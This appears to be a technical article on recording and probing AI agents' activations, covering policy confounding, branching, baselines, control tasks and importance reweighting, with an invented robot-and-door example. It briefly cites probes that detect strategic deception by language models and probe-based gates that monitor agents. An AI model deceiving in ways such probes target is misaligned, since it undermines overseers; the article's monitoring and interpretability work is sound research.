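# Recording an agent's activations with controlled branches from states it reached

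## Why free episodes and fixed stimuli each leave the encoding uncertain

An AI agent acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a maze, a shopping website or a phone. It receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a new observation that partly depends on that action, until the episode ends. Many agents choose their actions with a neural network. Researchers who want to understand or monitor such an agent often try to find out what information the network holds when it chooses an action. They do this by recording the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and looking for patterns in them. The results depend heavily on the situations the agent was in during recording.

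An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. An agent rarely sees its whole environment at once, so the policy works from the history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a_t = π(h_t, x_t), where π is the policy, x_t is the newest observation at step t and h_t is the memory of earlier steps. For an agent built on a large language model, most of that memory is the text in the model's context. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the current observation together with the history a decision state. Two robots on the same spot are in different decision states if they got there differently.

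A network turns its input into a choice through a series of layers, and its activations are the numbers those layers compute. The network encodes a variable, such as whether a door is locked, if its activations vary systematically with that variable. The usual tool for finding an encoding is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on recorded activations without changing the network. For each possible answer k, the probe computes a score l_k = w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. It predicts the answer with the highest score. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the variable can be recovered from the activations. The claim that the network uses the variable is stronger and needs other evidence.

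### A robot, a light and a door

An invented example, with made-up figures, illustrates the difficulty. A robot starts at one end of a corridor with a partition down the middle. A light by the start shows whether the door at the far end is locked. The robot glimpses the light once, walks down the left or right side of the partition, and at the door decides whether to use its key or push. By then it can no longer see the light, but it can still see which side it came down. Training has made it mostly go left when the door is locked and right when it is unlocked. An analyst records its activations in 1,000 decision states at the door.

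| | Arrived on the left | Arrived on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Door open | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The analyst trains a probe to predict the lock, and it is right 95% of the time. The probe could reach that accuracy even if the activations encoded only the arrival side and nothing about the light. A probe that predicts "locked" for left and "open" for right is correct in 475 + 475 = 950 of the 1,000 states. If the four combinations were equally common, with 250 states each, the same rule would be correct in 250 + 250 = 500 states, or 50%, which is chance.

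A second robot's network does encode the lock, with a random error in 5% of cases whichever side the robot came down. The expected accuracies are as follows.

| What the activations carry | The 1,000 recorded states | The 50 exceptions to the habit | 250 states of each combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival side only | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Lock, with 5% random error | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Two quite different networks have the same overall accuracy. On the 950 states that follow the habit, their scores are close, at 100% for the arrival side and 95% for the lock. The scores differ widely only on the 50 exceptions, where they are 0% and 95%.

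An analyst should look at those 50 separately, but they are an unusual sample. The robot may have gone left when the door was open because it misread the light. In that case its network may have stored the wrong answer, and a probe reading that stored answer would fail on exactly the same states as a probe reading the arrival side. The network might also encode both the side and the lock, and training data in which the two agree 95% of the time gives little basis for fitting a probe to the lock rather than the side.

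### Recording while the agent acts freely

The obvious way to record an agent's activations is to let it run. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes on the agent's activations from 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would step onto that square again and, if so, from which direction. They also predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, which way.

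Free running suits a question like this very well. The correct label for a square depends on what the agent does later in the episode, so it can be assigned only after the agent has continued playing. Every recorded state is also on-policy, meaning the agent reached it, with its full history, through its own choices. This removes the need to argue that the situations are relevant to how the agent behaves.

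Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the raw picture of the board instead of the activations. These did far worse, which is evidence that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the answers. The same check would be useful at the door, where the robot's current observation includes its position. A baseline probe on the raw observation would also score 95%, so the analyst would know that the probe on the activations had done no better than one on the input. The check would not show whether the network also encodes the lock.

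A competent agent's actions depend on what it has seen, and its later observations depend on its actions, so variables that are separate in the environment become correlated in the recordings. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes it from the confounding previously studied in imitation learning, where the agent plays no part in creating the false correlation.

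The main example in *Bad Habits* is close to the robot and its door. An agent in a T-shaped maze sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can see its location throughout. It must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end, and earns +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. Once it has learned to take one path for green and another for purple, it can choose its remaining moves from its location alone. Under the trained policy, the reward for standing on the green goal is +1, since the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone sets the location by intervention, written do(L = green goal), the reward can be +1 or −1.

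This affected how the trained network behaved. Suau and colleagues swapped only the colour of the signal in the agent's recent observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's actions in a state near the far end of the maze. By 100,000 steps, it had no influence there but more influence at the starting cell, and after its first action the agent chose its actions from its location alone. When a patch of ice pushed agents from one path onto the other, they could no longer choose the correct goal.

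So the side-only robot is a realistic possibility, and in some settings the expected one. But the evidence comes from tiny grid worlds, and the paper leaves open how far the effect extends to realistic ones. The effect appeared with PPO, a training method that learns only from the current policy's episodes. It mostly did not appear with DQN, which also learns from a store of older episodes, when that store was large. The swapping test also measures the agent's choices, so a signal that no longer affects them could still be present in the activations, which is what a probe is supposed to determine.

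### Recording with inputs chosen in advance

The other approach is to write the inputs beforehand and feed them to the network. The analyst decides which variables vary together and can make them independent. Aghzal and colleagues note that most successful explanations of what happens inside language models come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much control this gives. The researchers studied models that make quick decisions for agents, such as whether a phone task is finished, from a text that combines the current screen with a record of what the agent did. Ordinarily the record and the screen agree. The researchers built five versions of each decision point, varying whether the record listed the action, whether it claimed success and whether the screen showed the intended effect. They could then test probes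 only on states whose record claimed success, so the claim couldn't help the probes tell success from failure. On phone screens the probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for the models' own outputs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Ordinary episodes could hardly have supported this comparison, because the record and the screen would have disagreed too rarely.

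Variables can still be correlated when the inputs are written by hand. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a pilot with 300 hand-built worlds in which the variable of interest was where the path not chosen would have ended. In all 300, that end point also had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a reader who knew nothing about the path could find it by picking the lowest number. The researchers noticed this before recording any activations and changed the target, but a program that worked backwards from the lowest reward could still recover the new one.

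A harder problem is that the network may process a prescribed history differently from one the agent produced. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues encountered this when they used their probes as gates in live agents. Each gate blocked the agent from committing to a decision if the probe indicated that the last step had failed. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent completed 8.5% of 200 tasks without a gate. With a gate fitted on the prepared variants, it completed only 2.5%, because the gate blocked 95% of purchases. With a gate fitted on 480 states recorded from the same agent on other tasks, it completed 13.5%. The researchers attributed the first gate's failure to differences in the record, since the live agent writes a thought at every step and visits pages in different orders.

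The counts of completed tasks are small (17, 5 and 27, from one run each), and the researchers made 30% of actions fail silently in this test. A gate may block nearly everything because its threshold is misplaced, not because its probe can no longer detect the variable at all. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the two ways of fitting differed by only three percentage points. Still, the WebShop agent did worse with the first gate than with none, and the probe's scores on prepared inputs gave no indication of this.

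Other results are mixed on whether probes trained on artificial texts work on more realistic ones. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on synthetic reasoning texts and tested them on 35 real ones. The probes' readings contained no information about the model's eventual decision before it began to reason, and reflected the decision only as the reasoning unfolded. The paper attributes the lack of information before reasoning to a difference in texture between the synthetic texts and the model's own. In contrast, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and found that they separated honest from deceptive responses in more realistic settings with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

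How well such training carries over seems to depend on the variable, so good transfer for one variable is little evidence of good transfer for another. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. With real samples, the median AUROC was 0.87 for whether a situation is high-stakes, 0.75 for whether a reply is harmful, and 0.59 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

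A prescribed history can sometimes stand in for a real one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used general-knowledge questions to fit a probe for whether an answer is factual, then applied it throughout longer conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, the readings flipped, so that factual answers scored as non-factual. Readings for general questions stayed roughly the same. The researchers had replayed conversations that the model never took part in. When they held the conversation about consciousness with the model itself, keeping the user's side as close to the script as possible, they saw a similar shift. In this case, having the history mattered much more than who wrote it, though this rests on one conversation.

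For the door, the analyst would prepare 250 states of each combination, so the probe could no longer mistake the arrival side for the lock. But the analyst would also have to choose a history for the open/left states, a combination the robot produces 25 times in 1,000. One shortcut is to show the robot the light and then place it straight at the door. A memory that would have faded during the walk might then still be there, and the probe would find an encoding that is absent in ordinary episodes. If the network normally refreshes its memory of the light while walking, the probe could instead miss an encoding that is present in ordinary episodes. Suau and colleagues tried a similar placement in a second maze, where an agent has to collect a key before opening a door. They started the agent close to the door, in a cell it had previously reached only with the key. The PPO agents did badly because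 they had learned to treat that location as proof that they had the key.

Matched inputs can be hard to prepare in more open environments. Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent that sometimes chose buttons that did not exist on the page, and they wanted pairs of cases that differed in only one respect. They tried deleting the valid action that the agent had picked, but the agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs were too different to compare. A probe that predicted invented actions also got substantially worse when the researchers changed the text format of the list of available actions.

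### Three ways to combine them

Experimenters can't control which variables vary together in free episodes, and fixed stimuli may show situations the agent would never be in. Three hybrid designs each start with one method and add features of the other.

Branching means saving a decision state that the agent reached by its own choices and restarting from it several times, with or without a deliberate change. This addresses the lack of control while keeping a real history up to the branch. Luo and colleagues branched without making changes, sampling 40 continuations to estimate how well each of an agent's options on a shopping page would turn out.

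Sampling and reweighting selects recorded states, or weights them unequally, so that they count in proportion to how often the policy visits them (its occupancy). This makes a set of states chosen for other reasons more realistic. Different weights can instead balance the four combinations at the door.

Pairing addresses realism by recording both scripted episodes and the agent's own, then testing whether an encoding found in the scripted episodes also appears when the agent chooses its own actions.

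## Stating the claim and the states it covers

Which of these designs an analyst needs depends on the intended conclusion, so the analyst should write that conclusion down before recording. "The robot's network encodes the lock" is too vague, because it could mean that a probe works in the states the robot usually reaches, or that the robot uses its memory of the light to decide what to do at the door. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend first naming the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if computed without error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how researchers who skip this step measure one quantity and report another, for instance by decoding a concept and concluding that the network computes it.

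### Five claims about the lock

| Claim | What it means at the door | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding on visited states | A probe recovers the lock in states the robot reaches | Accuracy on new episodes of the robot's own, compared with a baseline |
| Decoding with correlates fixed | A probe recovers the lock among arrivals on the same side | Enough locked and open doors on each side |
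| Response to a single change | The activations differ if the light differed and nothing else did | Pairs of runs that differ only in the light |
| Use | The robot chooses between key and push because of what its network encodes about the lock | Changes to the activations, and a record of what they do to the choice |
| Extension to rare states | The relation also holds where the robot seldom or never goes | Recordings from those states, or a defended assumption that they are alike |

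Decoding on visited states is the easiest claim to establish. The robot that encodes only its arrival side passes this test at 95%. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts from one layer whether a language model will refuse a request. Its success supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Decoding can still be enough for a monitor that only has to work while the robot behaves as usual, because the monitor could read the arrival side.

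To hold the arrival side fixed, the analyst looks at the 500 states on the left, where the door was locked in 475 and open in 25. Answering "locked" every time would be right in 95% of them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on locked doors and the accuracy on open doors, would be 50% for that constant answer, but the 25 open-door states determine half the score. If the probe's true accuracy on open doors were 95%, an estimate from 25 independent states would have a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 25), or about 4.4 percentage points. Using all 25 for that estimate would also leave no open-door states for training.

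Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) faced the same shortage in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* They studied Toto, a network that forecasts measurements from computer systems. Some of the labels they probed for were correlated, so they repeated the tests within groups of series that shared the other labels. In one group, a probe for telling short sampling intervals from medium ones scored 0.697, compared with 0.586 for the same network with random weights. The score is macro-F1, which counts each category equally and has a maximum of 1. The test had only 11 to 19 series per category.

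Even if the robot always arrives from the same side, other variables can still correlate with the lock. If the robot walks more slowly after a "locked" signal, a probe could detect the time of arrival instead of the lock. A pair of runs with the same walk and a different light rules this out. The analyst has to change the light, because changing the lock after the robot has passed the light would not affect its activations at the door. Even if the activations respond to the light, they may shift in unrelated directions in different states. No single probe could then read the shift, so the response would not be a decodable encoding.

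### Why decoding and response do not show use

A third invented robot passes every test so far and still ignores the lock. Suppose two of its activations at the door matter. One, u, is +1 if the light showed "locked" and −1 if it showed "open". The other, v, is +1 if the robot came down the left and −1 if it came down the right. The network computes a score for using the key,

score = 0 × u + 3 × v,

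and the robot uses its key when the score is positive. A probe that reads u is right in all 1,000 recorded states, including the exceptions on each side. Changing only the light flips u. Yet u has no effect on the score, so the robot uses its key whenever it arrives on the left. Its behaviour gives little away, since side and lock agree in 950 of the 1,000 states and it then makes the right choice. The gap also occurs in language-model agents, where Luo and colleagues could often decode the better action in states where the agent chose a worse one.

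Showing that an agent uses information in its activations requires changing the activations and observing the agent's choice. A common method is to delete the direction that a probe reads and measure how much worse the network performs. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this deletion does not remove the variable. In a small network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, a new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the old one, at 1.000. In another that tracked whether a running count was odd or even, probe accuracy went from 0.987 before the deletion to 0.988 after it.

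Jiang's explanation would fit a robot whose network stores the lock twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first copy ruins the robot's choices if later layers read that copy, and changes nothing if they read the second. The lock remains decodable in both cases, so neither result shows whether the robot needs it. Jiang therefore deleted directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, against less than 0.03 for the random deletions. This is much better evidence of use, but a variable stored in a nonlinear form could survive the procedure. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the variable.

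Mavani and colleagues tried replacement instead of deletion. They blended Toto's activations with activations from a series that was about to become bursty, meaning that it would swing far from its usual level. Their probe's reading of future burstiness rose as intended, but the forecasts did not become consistently burstier than when the blended-in activations came from a random series.

### Which states an accuracy figure averages over

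An accuracy figure is an average, and its value depends on how often each state counts. For a policy π and episodes of T steps, the occupancy of a history h is

d(h) = (1/T) × Σₜ P(history at step t is h | π), with t running from 1 to T.

d(h) is the chance of landing on history h by picking one of the agent's episodes at random and then a random step in it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define the same quantity for states. If a(h) is the probability that a probe is right at h, its accuracy on visited states is the sum of d(h) × a(h) over all histories. Long histories rarely repeat exactly, so the analyst adds up d(h) over groups of similar ones. If episodes vary in length, the analyst must decide whether to weight episodes or steps equally.

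Suppose each of the robot's episodes has 20 steps and the robot chooses at the door on the last one (these figures are also invented). The 1,000 states at the door then come from 1,000 episodes with 20,000 states in all, so states at the door have a total occupancy of 1/20, or 5%. Locked doors reached on the left account for 0.475 × 1/20, or about 2.4%, and the 50 exceptions at the door account for 0.25%.

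Now suppose the analyst weights the episodes so that the four combinations of lock and side count equally and the side no longer helps predict the lock. A probe is right 98% of the time at each of the first 19 steps, while the robot's memory of the light is fresh. At the door, where the robot has to act on the lock, the probe is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Its accuracy over whole episodes is still (19 × 98 + 50) / 20 = 95.6%.

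An error rate measured in one policy's states can be much too low for another's. Ross and colleagues describe a policy that imitates an expert and errs at a rate ε in the states the expert visits. When the imitator runs its own episode of T steps, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes, because one mistake takes it to states the expert never showed it, where it makes more. With T = 20 and ε = 1%, that is up to 4 mistakes, compared with the 0.2 expected if the error rate stayed at 1%. A probe that only records doesn't change which states the agent reaches, but a probe used as a gate does, because it blocks actions.

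A history the robot never produces has d(h) = 0, so it contributes nothing to accuracy measured on free episodes, however many the analyst records. A claim that the result extends to rare states is therefore about a different population, which the analyst has to name, such as every arrival at the door after somebody has carried the robot across the partition. The analyst should also specify whether the fitted probe is supposed to work on that population or only the network's encoding of the variable is supposed to carry over. Mavani and colleagues fitted a probe on one collection of series to predict how far several measurements would shift together, then applied it unchanged to outside datasets, where it did worse than always guessing the average. They point out that a new probe fitted on the outside data might have found the variable, so the result shows that the original probe failed there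 but not whether the network encodes the variable.

A usable claim for the robot might read: "At the last step, with the four combinations of lock and side weighted equally, a linear probe on the final layer recovers the light's signal more accurately than a probe on the current observation does." This is specific enough for someone else to say what result would count against it.

### Comparing the probe with the raw observation

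That claim includes a comparison because a probe may succeed on information that is plain in the input. The usual check is a raw-observation baseline, which Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban. Mavani and colleagues found that the result of this comparison can vary greatly by label. For sampling interval, probing Toto's activations gave a score of 0.766, while the best model trained on the raw input scored 0.633. For the number of measurements in a series, the scores were 0.471 from the activations and 0.961 from the raw input. Reporting only the activation scores would have hidden how differently they compared with the baseline for the two labels.

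For an agent, the baseline's input determines what the comparison with the probe tests. At the door, comparing the probe with a baseline on the current observation, which scores 95%, tests whether the network has carried anything over from earlier steps. A baseline on the full history, which includes the light, could score 100%. No probe on the activations could beat that, since the network computes the activations from the same history. The comparison would then test whether the network has made the variable easier for a simple probe to read. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate the distinction with an encrypted document, which contains all the information in the original but is far less useful for finding out its topic.

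They also found a fault in subtracting the baseline's score. Suppose the robot's network stores only corrections to its habit, in a number e that is 0 when side and lock agree, +1 for a locked door reached on the right and −1 for an open door reached on the left. A probe on e alone gets the 50 exceptions right and can only guess on the other 950 cases, so it averages 50 + 475 = 525 correct out of 1,000, or 52.5%. That is 42.5 points below the baseline, so the network seems to contribute nothing. But combining e with the side predicts the lock every time. If s is +1 for left and −1 for right, the door is locked exactly when s + 2e is positive.

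Hewitt and colleagues' remedy is conditional probing. It trains one probe on the baseline input and another on the baseline input plus the activations, then reports the difference. In this example, the difference is 100% − 95% = 5 points. In the language model RoBERTa, the ordinary subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decreased in later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part of this information not already available from the individual words persisted into much deeper layers.

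The baseline should also be as strong as a sensible person would make it. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect whether a language model's answers to physics questions were sensitive to a shortcut. The probe beat a text classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, but a fitted measure of the model's own uncertainty by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141. The paper recommends paired comparison with a fitted baseline as the default.

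The result also depends on when the activations are recorded. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a policy's decision to act did only slightly better than an input-text classifier before the model reasoned, but substantially better afterwards. The paper takes this as evidence that decision information builds up during reasoning. To show that the activations add information beyond the written reasoning, an analyst would need a baseline that also includes that reasoning.

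### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A probe can also learn the answers itself, by memorising a label for each input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They probed a language model for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

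| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about the same on the real task. The control task shows that the neural network had far more capacity to memorise, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply elsewhere. An agent's states have no vocabulary, so the analyst has to decide what a probe might be recognising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides an example to follow for episodes. Its probes predicted whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would recover the correct answer. States from early in the chain did so more often. One control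 gave each position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

In the door example, the result can depend on how the labels are shuffled. If the analyst shuffles the lock labels across all 1,000 states, the accuracy of a probe on the side-only robot falls from 95% to about 50%. Its selectivity is 45 points, although the network encodes nothing about the light. Selectivity can therefore be high even when the activations don't encode the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes high selectivity as a sign that they do. Shuffling within each side removes the false success. The probe on the side-only robot then has a balanced accuracy of 50% on each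 side with real or shuffled labels. A probe that reads the lock from the robot with 5% random error scores 95% with real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones.

Later work has also questioned the logic of control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that activations may contain the information needed to predict even random labels. Activations that identify the word make the control task easier, and the analyst then wrongly attributes the resulting accuracy to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the probe and transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Memorising the labels takes many bits, so the analyst does not have to tune the probe for selectivity.

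A separate check is to run the whole analysis on the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that, in an experiment with 300 sentences, a probe on a fully randomised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A randomised version of the robot's network would still carry information about the arrival side and might retain some about the light. The analyst can attribute to training only what the trained network carries beyond that.

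## Sampling and reweighting the states an agent visits

Once the analyst has specified which states a claim covers, they need recordings that contain those states in the right proportions. A log of free episodes seldom does, because it usually has many near-identical steps and few exceptions like the 50 at the robot's door. The analyst can deal with this before recording activations, by choosing which logged states to use, or afterwards, by giving some states more weight than others.

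### Drawing states from a log

The log should have one row per step, recording the history up to that step, the episode, the task, the step number, and every variable the analyst may later want to balance. Before drawing any states, the analyst should assign each whole episode to either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring steps share most of their history, so a probe trained on one and tested on the other could succeed by recognising the episode. All attempts at the same task should also go in the same set. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, split their data by task when they tested how well activations and other signals predict that a coding agent's run will fail.

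There are four common ways to draw the states.

| Scheme | How the analyst draws a state | What the average over the sample estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform by step | Gives every step in the log the same chance | Accuracy at a random step, in proportion to occupancy |
| Uniform by episode | Picks an episode at random, then one of its steps | Accuracy with every episode counting equally |
| Stratified by a variable | Divides the steps into groups, called strata, and takes a set number from each | Accuracy if the groups had those sizes |
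| Matched to a reference | Takes from each group in proportion to its share of another set of states | Accuracy in that other set, if states within a group are alike |

The first two schemes give the same result for the robot, whose episodes all have 20 steps, but they differ when episode lengths vary. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in a second building the robot walks in circles for 24 steps in half its episodes and finishes the other half in 6. In 100 episodes, the looping ones supply 50 × 24 = 1,200 steps and the others 50 × 6 = 300, so 80% of the steps come from looping episodes. If a probe is right 60% of the time in looping episodes and 90% of the time in the others, its accuracy is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66% by step and 75% by episode. The step figure is relevant to a monitor that reads every step, and the episode figure to a claim about episodes.

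The training and test sets can be sampled differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, only 17% of one model's hidden states, averaged over tasks, recovered the correct answer when the researchers inserted them. They discarded surplus failures to train each probe on equal numbers of successes and failures, then tested it on all the held-out states in their natural proportions. This is a sensible default because the test set determines which population the accuracy describes.

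### Why position in the episode should be a stratum

It is worth stratifying the sample by step number even if the claim isn't about time, because the same direction in the activations can come to represent something else as the history grows.

Lampinen and colleagues, whose factuality probe flipped during long conversations, first showed the effect with a much shorter prompt that told a model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. A probe fitted without this prompt then scored false answers as more factual than true ones. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data made the probe more robust, but it still flipped over the longer conversations. When they replayed a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. In that case, strata based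 on the turn number alone would mix the two roles. The evidence comes from a small set of conversations, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change.

Pooling steps can hide information when its encoding drifts. In an invented version of the robot, one activation is +1 for a locked door and −1 for an open one during steps 1 to 10, and the signs reverse for steps 11 to 20. A linear probe on this activation, fitted to all 20 steps, scores 50%, because +1 goes with each answer equally often. Separate probes for the two halves each score 100% on their own half, but the first scores 0% on the second half. An analyst who pooled the steps would wrongly conclude that the network did not encode the lock. The analyst could detect the reversal by taking the same number of states from each range of steps and testing each range's probe on states from all the other ranges.

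Drift is sometimes slight. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes probes that read a model's predictions for a series of numbers. The researchers trained one probe on series of 3 to 40 values and another on series of 10 to 20, then tested both on lengths outside the narrower range. Both gave reasonably well-calibrated intervals, but the second did slightly worse, especially at lengths far from its training lengths.

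Position can also predict the label by itself. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had language-model agents write a plan early in a household task, then replayed the same actions with the planning exchange removed and measured how much the activations differed. Averaged over layers, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In data from the later actions, a baseline given only the step explained 57.5% of the variation on new tasks, while a probe on the activations explained 84.7%. The activations therefore carried information beyond the step, but much less than the 84.7% alone would suggest. Mehta and Datta call the result exploratory because they chose the layer using all the tasks, including the test tasks.

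Regression is an alternative when there are too few states to divide into strata. *When Context Changes* (2026) compares a probe's scores on a language model's successful and failed trials, which also differ in prompt length. The researchers fitted score = a + b × log(length) to both groups together and compared the groups' residuals. Regression uses every state but assumes that the chosen curve describes the effect of length.

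For a monitor that has to work while the agent is running, the analyst should count position in steps from the start. The halfway point of an episode depends on its final length, which is unknown until the episode ends and may itself be a clue to the outcome. But with counting from the start, short episodes drop out of the later positions. In the second building, every state after step 6 comes from a loop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 79,929 coding runs to test after two turns but only 35,554 after twenty. They also followed a fixed set of runs that had all lasted at least ten turns, to separate a change in the signal from a change in which runs remained.

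### Importance weights

Weights can correct the proportions after recording. Let q(h) be the probability of drawing state h from the log and p(h) its probability in the target population. The analyst wants the probe's accuracy in the target population, which is the sum of p(h) × a(h), where a(h) is the probability that the probe is right at h. Multiplying and dividing by q(h) gives

Σ p(h) × a(h) = Σ q(h) × (p(h) / q(h)) × a(h).

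The right-hand side is an average over the states drawn from q, with each state's value multiplied by its importance weight, w(h) = p(h) / q(h), the ratio of target probability to sampling probability. In practice, the analyst adds up the weights of the states where the probe was right and divides by the sum of all the weights.

In the second building, each of the 1,500 steps has a probability of 1/1,500 under uniform sampling by step. Under uniform sampling by episode, a looping step has a probability of 1/100 × 1/24 = 1/2,400, and a step in a short episode has a probability of 1/100 × 1/6 = 1/600. Reweighting the first sample to match the second gives looping steps a weight of 0.625 and steps in short episodes a weight of 2.5.

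At the door, the target is 25% for each combination of lock and side. In the log, the two habitual combinations make up 47.5% each and the two exceptional ones 2.5% each.

| | States | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual combinations | 950 | 0.25 / 0.475 = 0.526 | 500 |
| Exceptions | 50 | 0.25 / 0.025 = 10 | 500 |

With these weights, the accuracy of predicting the lock from the arrival side falls from 95% to 500 / 1,000 = 50%.

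The correction has a price in precision, since 50 states now provide half the weight. Analysts measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted independent observations that would be as precise:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²) = 190.

Weighting the 1,000 states so that each combination counts equally gives an effective sample size of 190. Keeping 25 states of each combination would also balance the sample but leave only 100 states. Collecting 250 of each would take about 10,000 free episodes, because each exceptional combination occurs 25 times in 1,000 episodes.

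This formula is an approximation. The paper on *balance* (2023), a Python package for correcting biased samples, notes that the related formula for the precision lost to weighting assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. The assumption holds for a probe with 95% accuracy in every combination, whose standard error rises from 0.7 percentage points without weights to 1.6 with them, calculated as √(0.95 × 0.05 / 190). It fails for a probe that is always right on habitual states but right 60% of the time on exceptions. That probe's weighted accuracy is 80%, and all its uncertainty comes from the 50 exceptions. With the counts fixed, its standard error is 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 3.5 points, compared with 2.9 from the formula. Reporting the accuracy and the number of states for each combination avoids relying on the approximation.

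Weights are less dependable for training a probe than for scoring it. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights affected neural-network classifiers less as training went on. For most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, the results eventually became indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. Penalising large coefficients restored some of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyse this loss of influence, which occurs when a model can separate the training data perfectly.

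A linear probe can usually fit every label when there are more activations than training states. This can easily happen, because models have many activations at each layer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Mehta and Datta studied has 4,096. Weighting the training states then has little effect on the probe. Training on a balanced subsample is safer, and the analyst can still use weights when scoring the probe on the test set.

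### Empty and nearly empty cells

Reweighting only works on states that the log contains. Suppose the robot had never come down the left when the door was open. The weight for that combination would be 0.25 / 0, which is undefined, and the weighted average would cover only the other three combinations. If the probe were right 95% of the time in each of those, its accuracy over all four could be anywhere from (3 × 95 + 0) / 4 = 71.25% to (3 × 95 + 100) / 4 = 96.25%. The data would lack overlap, the condition that every kind of state in the target population occurs in the recordings. The analyst could drop the combination from the claim or produce the missing states by branching or scripting.

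The effective sample size does not show whether a cell is empty. If the robot always followed its habit, the log would contain 500 locked doors reached on the left and 500 open ones reached on the right. Their weights would all be equal, so the effective sample size would be the full 1,000, even though half the target population was missing. The first check is therefore to count the states in each cell.

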